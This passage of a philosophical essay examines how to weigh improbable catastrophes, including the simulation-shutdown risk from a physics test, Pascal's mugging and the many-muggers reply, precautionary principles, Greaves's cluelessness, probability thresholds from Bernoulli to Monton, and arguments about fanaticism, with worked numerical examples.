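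Saad (2023) gives another example in *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, which examines the dangers and benefits of simulations that people might build. He thinks the worst catastrophes involving such simulations could easily be worth preventing even if their probability is low. He admits that his illustrative scenarios are "wild and speculative", but a very strange future isn't necessarily improbable. He gives a probability above 90% to people running at least thousands of large social simulations within a century, unless a catastrophe or strict regulation halts technological progress.

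Accepting strange risks demands little if it only means including them among the risks we consider. Greene asks physicists who want to run the test to take the risk into account when they justify it. They could do so and still go ahead, for example because they decide that simulators are just as likely to be disappointed if nobody makes the discovery.

Hansson gives an example of a far-fetched warning that we would all obey. A visitor to an arms factory puts a newly made pistol to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun when someone tells him not to, because it might be loaded. There is no reason to think it is, but he loses nothing by putting it down. Hansson contrasts this with a proposal to stop research on tiny devices that could carry drugs around the body, because they might turn out to be poisonous many years later. That warning is much less persuasive, since the devices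 might also cure people.

The opposite response is to exclude the asteroid along with the strange risks. Searches for smaller asteroids could continue, but physicists could run a collider with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone without having to justify it. Few people who find the cosmic-ray test ridiculous would want physicists to follow that rule.

### Denying that the probabilities are equal

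The symmetry objection fails for any absurd catastrophe that is far less likely than an asteroid impact, and most people who call a catastrophe absurd probably believe it is that unlikely. For example, we have almost no reason to believe the wizard's claim that he can prevent extinction, because nobody has evidence that spells work.

This response requires an estimate, however, and people are careless with very small numbers. In the article with the wizard, Matthews wrote that a donation to research on AI risk might reduce the chance of extinction by 10⁻¹⁷ or by 10⁻⁶⁶, and that nobody could tell which. Scott Alexander's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (Slate Star Codex, 2015) argues that 10⁻⁶⁶ is not a believable number. Alexander describes a presidential election between two named candidates that ends in a tie, and a researcher who wins the lottery for the second time in a row. Just afterward, the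 researcher is picked up by a tornado, hit by a meteorite and blown up by terrorists. Multiplying rough probabilities for these events gives about 10⁻⁶⁵, ten times Matthews's smaller figure.

Alexander adds that Matthews would still have to deal with asteroids, whose probability we know fairly well and which also threaten all future generations. A critic can't get rid of the argument by assigning tiny probabilities to the risks she dislikes, because it would still apply to asteroids. If she assigns a tiny probability to Greene's scenario, she should be able to explain which of the three factors is small. She might argue, for example, that computers can't produce consciousness or that simulators would fake the results, which are both claims about the world that other people can examine.

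She could also argue that the stakes are unequal. If we live in a simulation, the simulators would survive our termination, and there may be many other simulated worlds very like ours. Greene mentions this view in a footnote and replies that many cosmologists think the universe is probably infinite, in which case beings just like us would also survive if an unsimulated Earth were destroyed. But an unsimulated humanity might also have an enormous future in space, while simulators might never have meant to let our world run that long. Terminating a simulated world would then destroy less value than an asteroid impact in an unsimulated one.

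### Is strangeness a relevant difference?

If the cosmic-ray test is as dangerous as the asteroid, its weirdness is a poor reason to ignore it, because how weird a risk seems depends on who is thinking about it. A child who grows up with detailed virtual worlds may find the simulation hypothesis ordinary, while her grandmother finds it ridiculous. If strangeness mattered in itself, the grandmother could ignore the risk and the child could not, even if they agreed on its probability and the same event would kill them both. The risk would also begin to deserve attention as people got used to the idea, even if they had learned nothing new about its probability.

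Greene quotes the philosopher Phil Torres, who notes that much of modern science is also "fantastical" and that an idea should be judged by how well the evidence supports it.

Strangeness can still be evidence that a claim is false. An idea often seems strange because it conflicts with what we have observed or depends on things nobody has seen, such as spells. Suppose that one in ten ordinary-sounding predictions about technology comes true, but only one in ten thousand of those that sound like science fiction. Someone who knows nothing else about a prediction should consider it a thousand times less likely if it sounds like science fiction than if it sounds ordinary. Once she has studied the arguments for it, she may be able to estimate its probability more accurately than this rule of thumb allows. As with shaky estimates, she shouldn't count the same doubt twice.

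Hansson proposes a more useful distinction, between specific and unspecific possibilities. If a disaster is just as plausible whether or not we take an action, it is unspecific and gives us no reason for or against that action. He tests for this by asking whether the warning would apply equally well to the alternatives. For example, critics of nanotechnology warned that it would widen the gap between rich and poor countries. But any useful new technology might do the same, including whatever we developed instead, so Hansson thinks the warning probably isn't a reason to avoid nanotechnology in particular.

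The wizard seems to fail this test. We have no reason to think that paying him is more likely to save humanity than keeping the $10 or giving it to a rival wizard. Similarly, simulators might shut us down at any moment because their funding has run out, but that gives physicists no reason to cancel the cosmic-ray test. Greene's argument does better because he explains why this experiment might lead to a shutdown when others would not.

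Hansson's distinction therefore keeps many absurd catastrophes out of our decisions, but it doesn't separate strange risks from familiar ones. A war that might follow from anything we do is familiar and fails the test, while Greene's shutdown is strange and appears to pass. The distinction is also compatible with judging risks only by probability and stakes, provided that we look at how much an action changes the probability. If the chance of disaster is one in a million whether or not we act, the action changes it by zero. (Hansson himself would not put it this way, because he thinks we know too little about future nanotechnology to give its dangers meaningful probabilities. For him, a figure of one in a million for gray goo would be a mistake from the start.)

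Other differences could matter, such as whether people create the danger themselves. That difference would be a reason to treat the cosmic-ray test more strictly than the asteroid, whereas the critic wanted the opposite.

### How many equal risks can there be?

The symmetry objection is most worrying if the list of equally probable catastrophes is endless. Hansson is right that we can invent possible disasters without limit, but they can't all have a probability of one in a million. The following calculation uses only elementary probability and is not in Hansson's or Greene's paper.

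Humanity can go extinct only once. Take all the events that might be the first cause of extinction this century, and define them so that no two can both be the first cause. (If an asteroid and a plague finished us off together, the combination would count as a separate cause.) As with Thorstad's incompatible futures, their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. If there are n causes and each has probability p, then

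n × p ≤ 1, so n ≤ 1/p

There can be at most a million extinction risks with a probability of one in a million each, and that many would make extinction certain. If the total risk of extinction this century is 19%, the median estimate from the Oxford conference, there can be at most 190,000. For natural causes alone, Newberry reports an upper limit of one in 870 per century, which allows about 1,150.

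Suppose a critic lists 10,000 distinct catastrophes and shows that each really has a one-in-a-million chance of happening. The chance that one of them will happen is then 10,000 × 1/1,000,000, or 1%, and the expected number of deaths is 80 million. The critic meant to show that the equal-probability test leads to absurdity, but her list would show that humanity is in serious danger. Considering all these risks would also be manageable, since 45 people could get through the list in about a year if each risk took one person a day.

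The limit also helps us detect inflated estimates. If a critic invents two million wizards, each of whom threatens to destroy the world in a different way, their chances of being the one who does it can average at most one in two million. Describing the same catastrophe in more detail doesn't add risk either. If gray goo has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, that figure already includes the chance that it comes from a laboratory in Osaka and the chance that it comes from one in Leeds.

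At much smaller probabilities, the limit gives little help:

| Probability of each catastrophe | Most there can be | Total probability of 10,000 of them |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | One million | 1% |
| One in a billion | One billion | One in 100,000 |
| One in ten quadrillion | Ten quadrillion | One in a trillion |

The last row uses the probability that Pascal gave the mugger. At that level there could be more than a million catastrophes for every person alive, so the limit barely shortens the list. The combined risk is no longer alarming either. Suppose all eight billion people became muggers, and each threatened to destroy humanity in a different way unless paid $10, for a total of $80 billion. If each threat had a one-in-ten-quadrillion chance of being carried out, the chance of at least one being carried out would be about eight in ten million, which is still less than the risk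 from the asteroid.

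## What if the precaution carries an equal risk?

Those muggers all want to be paid, but for each of them there could be another who threatens to destroy humanity if anyone pays. If all the threats are equally credible, paying removes one set of dangers and creates another just as large, so the victims may as well keep their money. Real precautions can face the same problem. For each catastrophe a precaution might prevent, somebody can describe an opposite risk, another catastrophe that the precaution might cause.

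A critic who raises an opposite risk can accept that gray goo is as likely and as terrible as the asteroid, and agree to include it, but still oppose every precaution against it.

### From many gods to the precautionary principle

The many-gods objection to Pascal's wager has the same structure. The French philosopher Denis Diderot remarked that an imam could reason just as Pascal did. Duncan, in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, shows that this alone doesn't make unbelief as good a bet as belief. If one possible god saves only Christians and another saves only Muslims, both religions have infinite expected value, while the expected value of unbelief is still finite. A third god who saves everybody would make the value of unbelief infinite too, but only one of the three gods would save an unbeliever, while two would save a Christian or a Muslim. For unbelief to be as good a bet,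 there must also be a possible god who saves only sceptics.

Some critics think that such a god defeats the wager at any probability above zero, because the prize is infinite. Duncan disagrees, and asks us to imagine an urn with one white marble and 999,999 black ones. One lottery ticket wins if somebody draws a black marble, and another wins if the marble is white. With infinite happiness as the prize, both tickets have infinite expected value, yet nobody would hesitate between them. To make the probabilities count, Duncan replaces infinity with an enormous finite number, H. Let p be the probability of the Christians' god, q the probability of the sceptics' god, and f the worldly happiness that an unbeliever would expect to lose by becoming a Christian. She should convert if

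H × (p − q) > f

Because H is so large, f hardly matters, and the choice depends on whether p is greater than q. Duncan thinks a responsible person has no good grounds for saying that it is, so the wager fails.

In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson used a similar objection against the precautionary principle, the idea that we should guard against serious harm before science has fully established the danger. Turner and Hartzell (2004) explain in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that Manson found three parts in every version of the principle: a harmful effect, a standard of evidence for linking some activity to it, and a remedy. In the version he called the catastrophe principle, the effect is catastrophic and the link only has to be possible. Manson pointed out that any remedy might also lead to a catastrophe.

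His example was cutting greenhouse gas emissions, according to Rendall's workshop draft *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk* (2017). Cuts could conceivably cause a worldwide depression, which could bring militarist regimes to power, and those regimes could start a nuclear war. *Pascal and decision theory* (2003) similarly compares global warming that kills everyone with an economic collapse that ends in a nuclear winter.

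The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* summarises a more general objection from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. A strong precautionary principle requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment. But regulation carries such risks too, so the principle forbids both regulating and not regulating. Defenders reply that most versions cover only severe dangers, and that the risks of acting and of not acting are rarely equal. But they accept that a precaution shouldn't raise the overall level of threat.

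Raising the standard of evidence would exclude many far-fetched opposite risks, but Turner and Hartzell warn that if the standard is too high, the principle no longer applies to the uncertain dangers people wanted it for. The philosopher Hans Jonas thought we should pay more attention to prophecies of doom than to prophecies of bliss, but this doesn't help someone choose when there is a prophecy of doom about each option.

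### Simulators who want us to find out

Two philosophers have used an opposite risk to answer Greene's warning that simulators might shut us down if we discovered that we live in a simulation. They begin with several reasons for thinking that a shutdown is very improbable:

- The simulators may live in a simulation themselves. Suppose there are ten layers of worlds, with an unsimulated one at the bottom, and we are equally likely to be in any of the other nine. The chance that our simulators live in the bottom world is then only one in nine. Simulators who suspect that their own world is a simulation would probably want to know how a society reacts to the discovery.
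- The discovery might change very little. People would still have trees, jobs and climate change, and many already believe that someone created the world.
- Simulators in the bottom world could learn from it too. Their own scientists might one day find convincing but mistaken evidence that they live in a simulation, and our reaction would show what might happen next.
- The test might crash the program, but only if the programmers had done their work badly, and then many other events might crash it as well.

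The two philosophers argue that simulators interested in the discovery might shut down a world that seems unlikely ever to make it. So if the bare possibility of a shutdown is a reason not to run the test, it is also a reason to run it, and a precautionary principle that relies on that possibility gives no advice.

This is a good answer to an appeal to bare possibility, but Greene could compare the probabilities instead. Take the earlier figures of 25% for our living in a simulation, one in a thousand for a discovery and 0.4% for a shutdown in response. Let s be the chance that they would shut us down for never making the discovery but would spare us if we made it. The test removes this danger only if it succeeds, so

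probability added = 0.25 × 0.001 × 0.004

probability removed = 0.25 × 0.001 × s

The test makes us safer if s is above 0.4% and less safe if s is below it. If s is 0.5%, the test would lower the chance of a shutdown by one in four million. Nobody understands the simulators well enough to say whether s is above or below 0.4%. But physicists can run a postponed test later and cannot undo a discovery, which is a modest reason to wait unless the delay itself makes a shutdown more likely.

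### Many muggers

*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) uses opposite possibilities to solve Pascal's mugging. In its dialogue, Pascal is reaching for his wallet when a stranger points to the mugger's friends in the alley. One of them might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss precisely because he refused to pay. This is outlandish, but Pascal sees no reason to think it less likely than the mugger's promise. The two possibilities cancel out, so he keeps his wallet.

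This "many muggers" response assumes that for every far-fetched outcome of one choice, the other choice has a far-fetched outcome with the same probability and the same reward. Pascal can then pair these outcomes off and ignore them all. Hiller and Hasan think the mugger's trick is to make Pascal notice one outcome in a pair and overlook the other.

They don't want Pascal to ignore small probabilities in general. When he drives, his emissions have a slight chance of making the world worse and an even slighter chance of making it better. The two don't cancel, so he needs a good reason to make the trip. He also steps back from the mugger, who might knock him out. The mugger objects that the blow could come in any quadrillionth of a second, so the danger is made up of countless negligible ones. But stepping back makes every one of them less likely, and it exposes Pascal to no matching danger.

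The pairing has to be exact, however. The mugger has promised to reward Pascal for paying, and nobody has promised to reward him for refusing. Suppose Pascal's chance of getting the 1,000 quadrillion days is 0.51 in ten quadrillion if he pays and 0.49 in ten quadrillion if he refuses. The difference is 0.02 in ten quadrillion, so paying gains him an expected

10¹⁸ × 0.02 × 10⁻¹⁶ = 2 days of bliss

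The contents of his wallet are worth only one happy day, so he should still pay.

Hiller and Hasan reply that the mugger's promise is no evidence that paying him will help, because someone with magical powers would probably not need a stranger's wallet. If a magician is a thousand times less likely than an ordinary crook to mug people, the request makes it about a thousand times less likely that this man is a magician. They conclude that Pascal is no more likely to get the bliss by paying than by refusing. But the request lowers both probabilities without making them equal. If the mugger is a magician, he might be slightly more likely to keep his promise than to reward Pascal for refusing. As Hiller and Hasan acknowledge, Yudkowsky didn't think that opposite possibilities solved the problem he had named.

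### A pint of beer and two shops

The mugger in Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* also exploits small differences. He says a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will kill everyone. The only company close to a vaccine pays for its research by brewing the beer Pascal is drinking. Its vaccine plant needs another £2 for its electricity bill, so the mugger claims that humanity's fate depends on whether Pascal buys him a pint.

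Pascal thinks there is one chance in a billion that the plague is real. If it is, he gives the rest of the story one chance in a million, so the probability that all of it is true is 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁵. He also accepts Bostrom's conservative figure of ten quadrillion (10¹⁶) future lives. Buying the pint therefore saves an expected 10¹⁶ × 10⁻¹⁵ = 10 lives.

Pascal objects that humanity will probably die out early anyway, and puts the chance of that at 99%. This still leaves a tenth of a life, which is 2,000 days if an average life has 20,000, as the mugger assumes. The mugger mistakenly says 200 days, and Pascal buys the pint.

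The mugger then tells Pascal that he will face the same problem in every decision, even when nobody is trying to take his money. Suppose he has to choose between two shops. The road to one passes an important diplomatic building, and he might crash into an envoy who is about to conclude a treaty that would reduce the risk of nuclear war. Pascal replies that the same shop has calming blue packaging, while the other shop's is a fierce orange. If he helps the blue shop stay in business, some future leader might shop there, feel calmer and avoid a rash decision that would have endangered the world.

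Pascal hopes that stories like these balance out, so that he can choose the shop he prefers. The mugger admires the story but denies that it makes the two risks equal. He says even the smallest difference in probability is enough to decide. With ten quadrillion lives at stake, a difference of 10⁻²⁰ is worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻²⁰ = 10⁻⁴ lives, or two days of somebody's life, which easily outweighs a slightly longer drive.

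The mugger is right that two opposite stories need not be equally probable. We can explain how a coin might land on heads or on its edge, but heads is much more likely. Hiller and Hasan accept that their argument answers Balfour only where the risks are symmetrical. They believe some of the risks in his dialogue are symmetrical, but they don't explain why.

Pascal's position is still absurd, because he can't estimate probability differences of 10⁻²⁰ and would have to think about extinction every time he went shopping. He could avoid this problem by giving up expected value, but he refuses to do so.

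### Probability removed minus probability added

Suppose a precaution lowers the probability of one catastrophe by r and raises the probability of another, equally bad, by a. If each catastrophe would destroy value L and the precaution costs c, its expected benefit is greater than its cost when

(r − a) × L > c

This has the same form as Duncan's condition for the wager. The case for the precaution depends on the net reduction in risk, which is the probability removed minus the probability added. If L is enormous, the cost matters little unless r and a are almost equal, so we mainly need to know which is larger. If the two catastrophes would destroy different amounts of value, we have to multiply each probability by its own loss before subtracting.

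An opposite risk much smaller than the original danger can therefore cancel the benefit of a precaution. The earlier precaution against the machines cuts their risk by one part in a thousand, which removes only one chance in a billion, so an added risk of that size makes it useless. An opposite risk would have to reach one in two million to cancel the benefit of the telescope, which halves the asteroid risk.

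Supporters of the precaution can't dismiss an opposite risk by saying that one in a billion is too small to consider, because the benefit they claim is no more likely. Equally, a critic who relies on the opposite risk has to take the benefit seriously.

### When the evidence settles the direction

Rendall's draft discusses a dispute between two economists about climate change. Martin Weitzman warned of a small chance that the planet would warm by ten or even twenty degrees, and thought this possibility might justifiably dominate policy. William Nordhaus answered that people who reasoned this way would be overwhelmed by anxiety about an endless number of other terrible outcomes.

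Rendall thinks the objection would succeed if the losses were infinite. Emission cuts and continued emissions both have some chance of causing a catastrophe, so both would have an infinite expected loss. But if the losses are enormous but finite, the probabilities matter. Scientists understand how greenhouse gases warm the planet and have good reason to believe higher concentrations are more dangerous. No comparable evidence supports Manson's scenario, in which emission cuts lead to nuclear war.

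Some invented figures show how lopsided the comparison can be. Suppose deep cuts remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of a permanent catastrophe. For Manson's story, suppose the cuts have a 1% chance of causing a worldwide depression, the depression has a 5% chance of bringing militarists to power, they have a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war, and the war has a 2% chance of becoming a permanent catastrophe. The probability added is

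0.01 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0000005

or one in two million. The cuts remove 2,000 times as much risk as they add, and a critic would have to make all four steps nearly seven times as likely to reverse the result. We also shouldn't blame the cuts for the whole of the added risk, because unchecked warming might cause a depression too.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

With gray goo, we may not even know whether a precaution would help. Suppose ten laboratories are openly developing self-replicating machines, and each adds one in ten million to the risk of extinction, for a total of one in a million. Governments agree to ban the research. Nine laboratories close, but the tenth continues in secret, with no inspectors and nobody to call for help if something escapes. If secrecy makes it five times as dangerous, the total risk falls by half, to one in two million. If secrecy makes it twenty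 times as dangerous, the total doubles, to one in 500,000. The ban helps only if secrecy makes the laboratory less than ten times as dangerous, and nobody has data on that.

Greaves explains in *Cluelessness* when our ignorance lets us treat the two possibilities as cancelling out. Suppose you stop to help an old lady across the road. You both get home a little later, and you slightly delay other people on the way. Some of them conceive a child that day, and a delay of even a few seconds will almost certainly change which child they have. That child will do things that another would not have done, and so will its descendants. The good and bad effects are very unlikely to actually cancel out. If there were 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the total would on average end up about 80 units away from zero. You therefore can't be much more than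 50% confident that helping will turn out for the best.

You can still have a good reason to help the old lady. Perhaps a tyrant will be born if you help and a peacemaker if you don't, but it could just as well be the other way round. You have no evidence for either, so you should give them equal credence, and they cancel out when you compare expected values. The foreseeable benefit to her is then your reason to help. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness, where you don't know what the distant effects will be but your evidence about them is perfectly symmetrical.

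The reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, under which we should give equal credence to possibilities when our evidence favours none of them. Critics such as the philosopher James Lenman reject the principle, partly because its results can depend on how we divide up the possibilities. If I am about to take a book from my shelf, you might give a probability of one half to its being red, because it is either red or not, but only one tenth if you list ten possible colours. Greaves thinks the principle is much less troublesome than Lenman supposes, at least in cases like the old lady's. Hiller and Hasan need something like it too, because Pascal has no evidence that his far-fetched possibilities come in equally probable pairs.

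We face complex cluelessness when we have reasons to expect better long-term effects from one option, different reasons to expect them from the other, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. In the case of the ban, closing laboratories is a reason to expect less danger and driving one into secrecy is a reason to expect more, but the two reasons aren't symmetric. Greaves thinks nobody should apply indifference here. We can't treat r and a as equal just because we don't know which is larger.

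Balfour's two shops are harder to classify. Greaves counts even an extremely unlikely effect as foreseeable if our choice changes its probability in a definite direction. So Pascal can't ignore the envoy just because a crash is so improbable, although he may have no idea how to weigh the envoy against the packaging. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a reply to Greaves, argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes. Even the old lady's case may not be perfectly symmetrical, because stopping the traffic might make drivers slightly more impatient for the rest of the day.

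Rendall discusses a case in which the evidence barely favours either side. Television signals might attract aliens, who could destroy the Earth or save it from another threat, and the two chances are unlikely to be exactly equal. Suppose we suspect, very tentatively, that aliens would be more dangerous than helpful. Rendall asks whether that suspicion should determine if we broadcast *The Simpsons*. He agrees that the question sounds absurd, but thinks this may only be because we are used to television, and our familiarity with it doesn't show that broadcasting is safe.

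Even if we can't tell whether one precaution would help, another may be easier to judge. Turner and Hartzell distinguish between giving up a risky activity, making the harm less likely, limiting the damage and repairing it afterward. Each may create a different risk of its own. For example, the tenth laboratory has a reason to hide if its work is banned, but a reason to operate openly if a programme pays for stronger containment.

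Governments could also investigate before deciding. Suppose they think a secret laboratory is equally likely to be five or twenty times as dangerous as an open one. An immediate ban would leave an average risk of 1.25 in a million, higher than if they did nothing. If they could first find out which factor was right, they would impose the ban only if it was five, and the average risk would fall to 0.75 in a million. The equal odds are a guess, and people who are clueless in the complex sense may be unwilling to make one. But whatever the odds, finding out is useful if it takes few resources and might change the decision, provided nobody has to build the machines to do it.

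## May very small probabilities be ignored?

Pascal could easily have chosen between the two shops if he had treated a probability difference of 10⁻²⁰ as zero. Probability discounting is a general rule of this kind, under which you set every probability below some threshold to zero and then maximise expected value as usual. Pascal would then keep his wallet however much the mugger promised, without having to imagine a second mugger who rewards people for refusing.

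### From Bernoulli to Monton

In 1714, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested ignoring very small probabilities to solve a puzzle about a coin game, now called the St. Petersburg game. Somebody flips a fair coin until it lands heads and then pays you 2ⁿ dollars, where n is the number of flips. The game ends on flip n with probability 1/2ⁿ, so each possible length adds 1/2ⁿ × 2ⁿ = $1 to your expected winnings. Since the game has no maximum length, the expected winnings are infinite, yet few people would pay even $100 to play. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) quotes Bernoulli's answer that very improbable cases "must be neglected and counted for nulls".

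If we follow him, the game is worth about one dollar for each possible length we don't ignore, so its value depends on the threshold. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon set the threshold at one in 10,000, which he took to be the chance that a 56-year-old man will die within a day. The French mathematician Condorcet chose one in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's, because he thought nobody would worry about it. The philosopher Bradley Monton recently proposed one in two quadrillion, but he thinks people can set their own thresholds within reason.

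| Proposed by | Threshold | Value of the coin game | A one-in-a-million asteroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | About $13 | Ignored |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | About $17 | Ignored |
| Monton | 1 in 2 quadrillion | About $50 | Counted |

Buffon's reason for his figure is weak, because a chance that one man can sensibly ignore may matter a great deal to someone responsible for many people. An insurer with 10,000 such customers should expect one of them to die today.

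In Pascal's mugging, Pascal gives the mugger's promise a probability of one in ten quadrillion. That is below Monton's threshold, but the probabilities of the asteroid and gray goo are far above it. All three are below Buffon's threshold. Two equal probabilities are always on the same side of a threshold, so discounting only limits how small the probabilities can be for the equal-probability test to apply.

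The philosopher Nick Smith makes a weaker claim than Monton's, that we may ignore very small probabilities but don't have to. If this leaves a person free only to choose a threshold, and she uses the same one for gray goo and the asteroid, she must either ignore both risks or count both.

Kosonen also discusses the objection that no threshold removes all the troubling choices. If we set the threshold just below one in two quadrillion, a one-in-two-quadrillion chance of a large enough benefit is still better than any finite benefit we could have for certain. Choosing that chance seems hardly more sensible than choosing a slightly smaller one. A vague threshold might make the problem a little less severe.

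Even with Monton's threshold, Pascal might have to give Balfour's mugger a free pint. Pascal gave the mugger's story about the plague a probability of one in a quadrillion, which is twice the threshold. But because he also expected humanity to die out early, the probability that the story is true and humanity has a long future is only one in 100 quadrillion, which he could ignore. So he has to decide what counts as a single possibility before he can apply the threshold.

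### One risk or many?

Suppose a catastrophe has a probability of one in 10,000 per century. If the risk is spread evenly over the century, that is about one in a million per year. If the catastrophe is equally likely to begin in any of ten regions, it is about one in ten million per region per year. Under Condorcet's threshold, a government must consider this risk if it plans by the century, but may ignore it every year if it plans one year at a time.

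Ignoring small probabilities can also lead someone to treat two equally probable catastrophes differently, just because she lists one as a single event and divides the other into several. In the earlier example, ten laboratories each add one in ten million to the risk from self-replicating machines, for a total of one in a million. Someone who ignores probabilities below one in five million would count a one-in-a-million risk from an asteroid but could ignore every laboratory.

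In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) argues that theories of this kind inevitably depend on how we divide up the possibilities. If we describe the possibilities in enough detail, we could end up ignoring everything. A pack of 52 cards has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders. The probability of each is far below Monton's threshold, but every shuffle produces one of them. Cibinel's *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) concerns lotteries of this sort, in which every outcome is improbable and none seems safe to ignore.

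Risks can also be divided among people. Kosonen imagines someone who fires into the air at a crowded celebration, giving everyone a few seconds of excitement. Suppose there are 200,000 people and each has a one-in-250,000 chance of being hit by the single bullet, so there is an 80% chance that it hits somebody. If each person ignores her own risk as negligible, the shot seems good for everyone, though it will probably injure or kill one of them.

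The same question arises with ordinary safety habits. A driver's chance of a serious crash on any one journey is small, but she can treat wearing a seat belt as a habit that protects her over thousands of journeys. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* agrees with Greaves and MacAskill that wearing seat belts and helmets isn't fanatical, but denies that these habits justify sacrifices of any size for a one-in-a-million chance of a very large benefit.

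### Repairing the rule

Kosonen considers grouping outcomes by their value. If it makes no difference which laboratory destroys the world, we should add the ten risks together before applying the threshold. This works when the outcomes are exactly equal in value. But extinction on Tuesday gives people one more day of life than extinction on Monday, so a strict version of the rule would have to treat them separately.

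*Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) describes two other ways to repair the rule. We could ignore only outcomes that are much less probable than the most probable one, or ignore the least probable outcomes until their combined probability reaches a limit. Both work better than a fixed threshold in the pack of cards example, but they can still give different results when one outcome is divided into many that differ only slightly.

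A more promising rule, tail discounting, avoids these problems. You list the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignore a small part at each end, such as the worst 0.01% and the best 0.01%. How finely you divide the outcomes doesn't matter, because extinction on Monday and extinction on Tuesday will be next to each other on the list.

This rule has the surprising consequence that whether a small extinction risk matters depends on how many other risks there are. Suppose the total risk this century is 19%, the median estimate from the Oxford conference, including a one-in-a-million chance of extinction from gray goo. Ignoring the worst 0.01% of outcomes still leaves an 18.99% chance of extinction. Eliminating the gray goo risk would lower this figure by one in a million, and the whole reduction would count. But if an asteroid were the only thing that could kill everyone, its one-in-a-million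 risk would fall entirely within the ignored part, and removing it would count for nothing.

Kosonen thinks the most serious problem for every version may be the money pump, a series of trades in which a person pays for something she could have kept for free. Suppose Anna uses Buffon's threshold and has a ticket that gives her a one-in-5,000 chance of an enormous prize, but only if a die lands on six. Her overall chance is one in 30,000, which she ignores, so she pays ten cents to exchange the ticket for a promise of $10 if the die lands on six.

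The die lands on six. Her old ticket now has a one-in-5,000 chance of winning, which is above her threshold, so she gives up the $10 and pays another ten cents to get it back. She has the ticket she started with but is 20 cents poorer. If the die had landed on any other number, she would have lost ten cents and gained nothing.

Anna could avoid the loss by making a plan before the roll and sticking to it. Kosonen examines several responses of this kind and concludes that each either fails against some version of the money pump or has other unacceptable consequences.

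### Which probability has to pass?

So far we have applied the threshold to the chance of the catastrophe. We could also apply it to the chance that a programme prevents the catastrophe, or that one person's contribution makes the difference.

Kosonen has an example with an asteroid and many separate defence systems, to which we can add some invented numbers. Astronomers find an asteroid that has a 1% chance of hitting the Earth and killing everyone. There are 30,000 small interceptors, each with its own operator, and each has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of deflecting the asteroid. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9999^30,000, or about 95%. So

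probability that the programme saves humanity = 0.01 × 0.95 ≈ 1 in 105

One operator makes the difference only if the asteroid is going to hit, her interceptor works and all the others fail:

0.01 × 0.0001 × 0.05 ≈ 1 in 20 million

The table compares this with the same programme against a one-in-a-million risk:

| What the probability measures | 1% asteroid risk | One-in-a-million asteroid risk |
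|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe happens if nobody acts | 1 in 100 | 1 in a million |
| The whole programme prevents it | 1 in 105 | 1 in 1.05 million |
| One operator makes the difference | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 200 billion |

If the asteroid has a 1% chance of hitting and each operator applies Buffon's threshold to her own contribution, nobody launches. The expected number of deaths is then 80 million, and the programme would have prevented 76 million of them. Under Monton's threshold, none of the six probabilities would be ignored.

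Operators could instead ask whether they can make a difference together. The programme as a whole easily passes Buffon's threshold, so all of them should launch. But Kosonen points out that each person's duty would then depend on what other people can do, even distant people she can't influence. Suppose there were only one interceptor. Launching it would have a one-in-a-million chance of saving humanity, or 8,000 expected lives, but under this rule its operator wouldn't need to launch. With 30,000 interceptors, each launch saves only about 400 expected lives, because another interceptor will probably succeed anyway, yet every operator must launch.

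When a government decides whether to launch the whole programme, the programme's probability is the natural one to use. The catastrophe's own probability is still the right one for the equal-probability test, which only determines what risks we should consider.

Applying a threshold to programmes could lead us to treat two equal risks differently, even if both pass this test. In the first section's example, a telescope has one chance in two million of preventing extinction by asteroid, and the precaution against the machines has only one chance in a billion of preventing that catastrophe. Anyone who ignores chances below one in 100 million would consider the telescope and dismiss the precaution. That would be a consistent reason to act on only one of the risks, but it depends on what we can do about them and would change if somebody invented a better precaution.

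### The case for fanaticism

If we ignore no probability, however small, and the value of outcomes has no upper limit, we arrive at fanaticism, the view that for any tiny chance and any modest benefit, some benefit is so large that the tiny chance of it is better than the modest one for certain. Most people would reject the gamble in Tarsney's example, where you can either have a hundred-year life full of everything that makes life good or take a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of an even better life, with immediate death otherwise.

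Kosonen imagines Satan making a similar offer to all of humanity. Satan will flip a coin every fifty years. If it lands heads, he will create an enormous number of happy planets, but each time it lands tails, everyone on Earth will be tortured until the next flip. The coin is so biased that it will almost certainly not land heads even once in 20 million flips. Satan makes the reward large enough to compensate, so Pascal accepts, and people suffer for a billion years.

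This story also weakens the common defence that maximising expected value gives better results in the long run. A gambler who makes many favourable bets will probably end up close to the average, but people who accept Satan's offer will almost certainly do worse than people who refuse, however often he repeats it.

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson nevertheless defends fanaticism. One argument for it proceeds by small steps:

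1. Whatever chance you have of some benefit, a chance 1% smaller of a sufficiently larger benefit would be better.
2. If A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.
3. You can repeat the exchange in step 1 as often as you like.
4. So a tiny chance of a vast benefit is better than a modest benefit you could have for certain.

Suppose you can save one life for certain, but can repeatedly exchange your current option for one that would save ten times as many lives with a 1% lower chance of success. Each exchange looks excellent because it multiplies the expected number of lives saved by 9.9. After 1,375 exchanges, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a million, and after 3,666 it is below the probability that Pascal gave to the mugger keeping his promise.

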